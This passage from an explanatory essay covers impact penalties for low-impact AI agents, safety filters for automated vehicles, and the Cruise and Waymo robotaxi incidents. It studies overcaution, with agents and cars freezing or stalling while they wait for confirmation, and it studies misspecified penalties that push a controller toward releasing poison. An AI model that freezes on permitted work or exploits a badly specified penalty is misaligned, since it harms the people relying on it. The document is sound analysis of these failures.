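Even with a safe baseline, the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a plant that isn't running. If one reaction releases a little poison and another releases a lot of oxygen, the controller chooses the one that releases poison. Increasing the penalty weight only shuts the plant down. Auxiliary goals could distinguish the two kinds of waste, but only if the designer chose goals that the poison would interfere with.

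Chaotic systems create a different difficulty, because moving an arm slightly can change the weather weeks later. An agent that compares exact states will therefore find that every action has an enormous impact. It will then do nothing, unless its penalty weight is so low that it might cause real damage. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting consequences, because it foresees more of these accidental differences.

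Armstrong and Levinstein therefore compare probabilities rather than exact outcomes. They can't use KL divergence, because a world with the AI switched on is impossible in the baseline, so the divergence would be infinite. Instead, they describe the world with a huge number of broad variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai. One of their penalties is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any single combination of values.

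That formula can miss large effects. Suppose a hundred yes-or-no variables would behave like independent coin tosses without the AI. If the AI fixed the values of fifty of them, no combination of all hundred values would become more likely by more than 2^−50, which is less than one in 10^15. Adding up the differences would reveal the change, because the total variation distance between the two distributions would be almost 1. Armstrong and Levinstein do mention "softer" alternatives to the maximum.

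Comparing probabilities also doesn't show who caused an outcome. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a person who walks into a room has a 10 percent chance of knocking over a vase. An agent could keep the person out and break the vase itself one time in ten without changing the overall probability that it breaks. Krakovna and colleagues would prefer to compare the agent's behaviour with inaction under the same chance events, which would reveal both acts. But nobody can replay the same chance events outside a simulator, and comparing exact histories brings back the problem with chaos.

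### Choosing the weight

Most of these methods use the weighted form, so the designer has to find a suitable β. The designer could start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this may not be safe. The designer could lower the weight a million times with no effect, and the next step could take the agent past useful behaviour into dangerous behaviour. For some tasks, there may be no safe weight.

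In these experiments, too large a penalty weight can stop the agent from doing its task. In the five small tasks, reaching the goal ends the episode and with it every auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scale, so the agent's net reward for reaching the goal is 1 − β. When β is above 1, the agent never reaches the goal. In SafeLife, raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving.

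*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts while the system runs, and guarantees a limit on the rate of violations. It also lets the designer use any scoring function in place of the auxiliary goals. However, the guarantee doesn't limit how serious each violation is.

A success threshold removes the need for a weight. An agent that must succeed nine times in ten can't choose to do nothing, and the impact that the task requires no longer counts against it. The agent looks for the least disruptive way to succeed, but if every way is destructive, it will still choose one. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* avoids this by reversing the order. The agent must first satisfy a limit on harm to others, and it pursues its own objective only within that limit, so some tasks go undone.

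Armstrong and Levinstein point out that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact, so a limit on each agent may still be too loose when there are many of them. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and output of the others, but describe this as a patch for one known problem, with no proof that other problems don't remain.

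## Vehicles whose safe default is to stop

A car on a motorway can crash if its controller does nothing, so engineers usually make stopping the default for self-driving vehicles. Much vehicle safety software also works like an agent with a bounded goal.

### Safety filters

A safety filter sits between a controller and a machine. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes it as a mechanism that continuously monitors the system and modifies the intended action when it detects a risk. The intended action, or nominal command, may come from a person, a planner or a learned policy. Some filters replace an unsafe command with one from a fallback policy, such as hard braking. Others look for the nearest safe command by solving this problem at every control step:

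minimize ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −κh

Here u is the command the machine receives, u₀ is the nominal command, and h is a safety margin that stays positive while the system is safe. The constraint is a simple form of the control barrier condition. It lets the margin shrink by at most a fixed fraction κ of its current size per second, so the margin can approach zero but never cross it.

Suppose a car is 20 m from an obstacle and κ is 0.5 per second. The margin shrinks at the car's speed, so the speed may not exceed 0.5 × 20 = 10 m/s. If the nominal speed is 15 m/s, the filter minimizes (v − 15)² over all speeds v up to 10, which gives 10 m/s. The limit then falls with the margin. After two seconds the car is 7.4 m from the obstacle and moving at 3.7 m/s, and after six seconds it is 1 m away and moving at 0.5 m/s. If the nominal speed had been 8 m/s, the filter would not have changed it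 until the margin fell below 16 m.

This is the threshold form of the problem, with safety replacing success and the nominal command replacing the reference policy. The filter first meets the safety requirement, then minimizes the distance from the nominal command. A weighted version would compromise between the two. For example, if the designer replaced the limit with a penalty of four times the squared excess over 10 m/s, the car would drive at 11 m/s. If both commands carry normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation, minimizing the squared distance also minimizes KL, by the formula given earlier for robot control.

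The example assumes the car can change speed instantly. A real car has to brake, and at 5 m/s² it needs 22.5 m to stop from 15 m/s, so it would hit an obstacle 20 m away. *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* (2025), which applies these filters to automated vehicles, stresses that the method works only if h is a valid barrier function, meaning that some available command can always satisfy the condition. For a car approaching a fixed obstacle, a better margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, which is already −2.5 m here. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) surveys control barrier functions together with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for calculating the states from which a system can still avoid danger.

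A filter that minimizes only the current correction can also act late. With a nominal speed of 15 m/s, the filter in the example does nothing until the obstacle is 30 m away, then slows the car almost to a standstill. Changing lanes earlier might have required only a small correction. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) therefore trains a network to estimate the smallest total deviation from the nominal controller needed for the rest of the journey. The filter can then make a preventive correction even when the current command is safe. The barrier condition remains a hard constraint, while the new requirement can be relaxed if the two conflict.

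### A car on a rail crossing

If the same car is stopped on a rail crossing, with an obstacle still 20 m ahead, its nominal speed is zero because its default is to stop. The condition allows any speed up to 10 m/s, so a speed of zero satisfies it without deviating from the nominal command. The filter will therefore never move the car, even if a train is coming. Counting deviations over the whole journey doesn't help, because staying still always matches the nominal command.

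The fault is that the safety condition sets only a maximum speed. Suppose a train will arrive in 8 seconds, the car must travel 10 m to clear the track, and the designer wants 3 seconds to spare. The car then needs a speed of at least 10/5 = 2 m/s. If the designer adds this minimum as a second condition, the filter moves the car at exactly 2 m/s, the permitted speed closest to zero.

But if a queue of traffic leaves only 2 m of free road ahead, the car cannot get off the track by driving forward at any speed. It could have avoided this only by waiting before the crossing until there was room on the other side. Whether stopping is safe can therefore depend on a decision made several seconds earlier.

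Another remedy is to require progress as well as safety. Engineers call this requirement liveness, meaning that something good eventually happens. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) combines the two requirements. A success threshold also rules out constant inaction, but a car that must complete 99 percent of its trips could still remain on the crossing on one trip in a hundred, so the condition about trains is still needed.

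According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1541*, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix on January 7, 2026, and stopped as a train approached. Its passenger got out, and the car continued along the tracks near another train. NDTV's *Waymo Self-Driving Car With Passenger Inside Gets Stuck On Rail Track* reports that the incident happened near construction work and a recently added track, and that the transit agency confirmed nobody was hurt. Neither account establishes why the car stopped, so it may not have been following a default.

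### How much filters intervene

Filters behave differently when the nominal command comes from someone who wants to move. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) tested one on a real car while a driver tried to race around an oval track. On the straights, the filter mostly left the driver's steering and torque alone. Near the edges of the track, it changed the wheels' steering angle by up to 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees) and kept the car on the track through a turn the driver had misjudged.

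People may dislike such corrections if they come suddenly. *Safety with Agency* (2025) tested human drivers in motorsport with a new filter designed to intervene early and smoothly, with a conventional filter, and with no assistance. The new filter improved safety and satisfaction compared with unassisted driving, without reducing drivers' sense of control. Drivers found it more comfortable than the conventional filter.

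The size of the corrections also indicates how well a learned driving policy fits the safety condition. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) calculated the corrections that a filter would have made to several policies, but didn't apply them. The study's measure of correction, called activation degree, was 1.3 percent for the best policy trained with a reward based on the barrier condition, 1.9 percent for one trained with a reward based on time to collision, and 10.0 percent for one trained with a reward based on distance. These figures measure agreement with the barrier condition, so they wouldn't reveal a danger that the condition leaves out.

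In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), filtered cars replaced recorded human drivers at a roundabout. In one case, the human driver had stopped and waited 3 seconds for another car, while the filtered car entered ahead of that car at 10 m/s. In another, the human driver had waited 5.4 seconds, but the filtered car went first, and the car already on the roundabout had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s.

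The study presents this as worthwhile because a short delay for one driver spares another a longer wait. An agent anchored to human driving would presumably have waited more often. The filter favors neither stopping nor going, so when the nominal command is to keep moving, the car keeps moving whenever the safety condition allows. The comparison excluded pedestrians, whose presence might have changed how often going first was safe.

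### Pulling over with a person under the car

A robotaxi needs a default for when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The industry calls the result a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest level available.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath. This timeline comes from Koopman and the investigation by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) released with its lawyers' report.

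| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
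| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotations makes the car begin another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the car's default after a collision was to pull over out of traffic in many cases and remain stationary in others. The choice depended on what the car had hit, where, and how severe the impact seemed. A frontal collision with a pedestrian should have led to an emergency stop.

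The software did not detect that the pedestrian was in front of the car and then under it. The car was so close to her that its body hid all but one raised leg from the lidar, the laser sensors that the collision system relied on. Because the system could not track her consistently, it placed her at the side of the car and selected the less severe response, which was to stop in the outermost lane.

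The car was already in that lane. It moved anyway because a map used by the software had the lane's edge in the wrong place, which Exponent considers a contributing factor. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was despite misjudging the collision.

Exponent rules out a failure to recognize a human being as a cause of the second movement. After a collision, the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. But it got her position wrong. One of the car's cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them.

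Exponent concludes that the first impact may have been unavoidable and that most human drivers would have struggled to prevent it. Koopman cites Exponent's own stopping calculations to argue that braking immediately when the pedestrian entered the lane would have avoided it. There is no such dispute about the second movement. Exponent writes that an attentive driver would have known that an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

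The pedestrian was severely injured, though nobody can say exactly how much of the injury came from the dragging. According to Koopman, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet if the wheel mismatch had not stopped it.

California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation on October 24, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later, then recalled the software in 950 cars. It reported that the car would have remained stationary with the updated collision software. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025, noting in *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) that Cruise had ceased operations.

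Koopman favours a broader rule than the recall describes. The car had recently detected a pedestrian who was likely to have been struck, and then lost track of her. He argues that a car in that situation shouldn't move again without at least an override from remote staff. His rule would cover many collisions that the software misreads, because it depends on what the car hasn't ruled out.

Braking also has risks. Cruise recalled earlier software because it could make a car brake unexpectedly when another vehicle or a cyclist suddenly came close behind (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, 2024). The regulator had received three reports of rear-end collisions after hard braking. Cruise maintained that its cars rarely braked this way, and much less often than human drivers do, and that later updates had reduced it further.

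### Waiting for help at dark traffic lights

Two years after the Cruise car did harm in San Francisco by leaving the place where it had stopped, Waymo's cars caused trouble there by staying where they were. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and knocked out many traffic lights.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop by default, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. On one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark signals. So many asked for confirmation that a backlog of requests formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested.

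The Voice of San Francisco reports testimony that the cars managed well early in the blackout but made more remote checks as it continued into the evening. A simple queue shows how a cautious rule can work in small outages and fail in a large one, even when each car's own situation is the same. Suppose remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute. They keep up with 8 requests a minute, but at 12 the backlog grows by two every minute, and a car that asks after an hour waits 12 minutes.

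The cars lacked information about the outage as a whole. A single dark signal might be a local fault, or the car might have misread it, so a check is sensible. If every signal in the district is dark for the same known reason, repeating the check at each intersection adds much less information. Waymo acknowledged that it had set up these checks out of caution during its early deployment and needed to adapt them to its current scale.

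SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's emergency services, gives figures for the disruption. Waymo had 829 cars in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m., and they had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, or nearly two per car. In 96 percent of these, the car eventually drove on without manual retrieval. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 manual retrievals. (It also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which appears to confuse stoppages with cars.)

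The most serious effects were on emergency services and public transport:

- A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- Firefighters had to move a car that was blocking traffic at the burning substation.
- Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a separate fire.
- Seven reports described Waymo cars blocking public transport vehicles, one of which was 41 minutes late.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. SFMTA warns that its records are incomplete and that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the outage. Reported incidents involving driverless cars nevertheless rose from 6 on the previous Saturday to 42.

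Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the company's software and remote staff handle each car separately. One car stopped in an empty street leaves room to pass, but several stopped near the same intersection can block it.

Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Ending new trips did not by itself clear the cars already in the road. Waymo directed the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

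Waymo has since given its cars more information about regional outages so they can cross intersections with dark signals more decisively. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologized and described further changes, including more training for hotline staff and a system for handling urgent problems first. It declined to disclose how many remote operators it has per car, or how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Without those figures, outsiders can't easily judge whether the changes would be enough in a larger outage.

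### Choosing a default for each state

These incidents call for opposite corrections. Koopman would have made the Cruise car wait for remote approval before moving, but waiting for such approval kept Waymo's cars in the road. Replacing "pull over" with "stop and ask" everywhere would prevent the Cruise accident but make the Waymo disruption worse.

Let c be the harm from staying put, H the harm from dragging a trapped person, and q the probability that someone is under the car. If moving is otherwise harmless, the car should stay whenever qH is greater than c. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should stay even when the chance is slightly more than one in 10,000. But c is much larger if an ambulance is waiting behind the car or a train is approaching, and q is close to zero if the car has merely stopped at a dark traffic light.

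Cruise did vary its defaults with the car's condition. Exponent's report includes the company's classification of malfunctions, which it called degraded states:

| Degraded state | Malfunction | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault that needs service | Keeps working for the rest of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Completes its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
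| 3 | Fault that puts its driving ability at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving functions | Slows gradually while steering away from areas such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving functions | Stops quickly in its lane |

The table is sensible for a car with a fault. One that can still steer should avoid stopping in an intersection, while one that has lost its main driving functions shouldn't attempt a longer manoeuvre. But Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the accident, and the car was working properly when it started to pull over. The car's separate rules for collisions took its surroundings into account, but they failed because the software got those surroundings wrong.

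A default that depends on the state also needs a rule for when the car is uncertain about the state. One option is to choose the action that does the least harm across all the states the car can't rule out. That usually means staying still after a collision with a person whose position is unknown, and leaving a rail crossing if the way ahead is clear.

The car can also ask a person, as the pessimistic imitator described earlier does when its models disagree. But the car has to do something while it waits for an answer, and standing still in a lane also has consequences. The guarantee that the imitator's requests become rare applies to a single agent learning over time. If a fleet meets the same unfamiliar event, its cars can send hundreds of requests at once, when staff are least able to answer them.

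The designer also can't settle every case alone, because much of the harm from a stopped car falls on other people. SFMTA asked California's regulators to require companies to draw up emergency plans in consultation with city agencies, test them in joint exercises, and update them as their fleets grow. In a July 2026 letter to operators, quoted in Stumpf's *'Public Trust Is Earned'*, the head of NHTSA said that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme edge cases". He described cars that had blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others that had driven into active emergency scenes.

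California will penalize robotaxi companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026). The rule gives companies a reason to clear such cars faster, but half an hour is a long time to delay an ambulance, so a company could comply and still have chosen a dangerous default.
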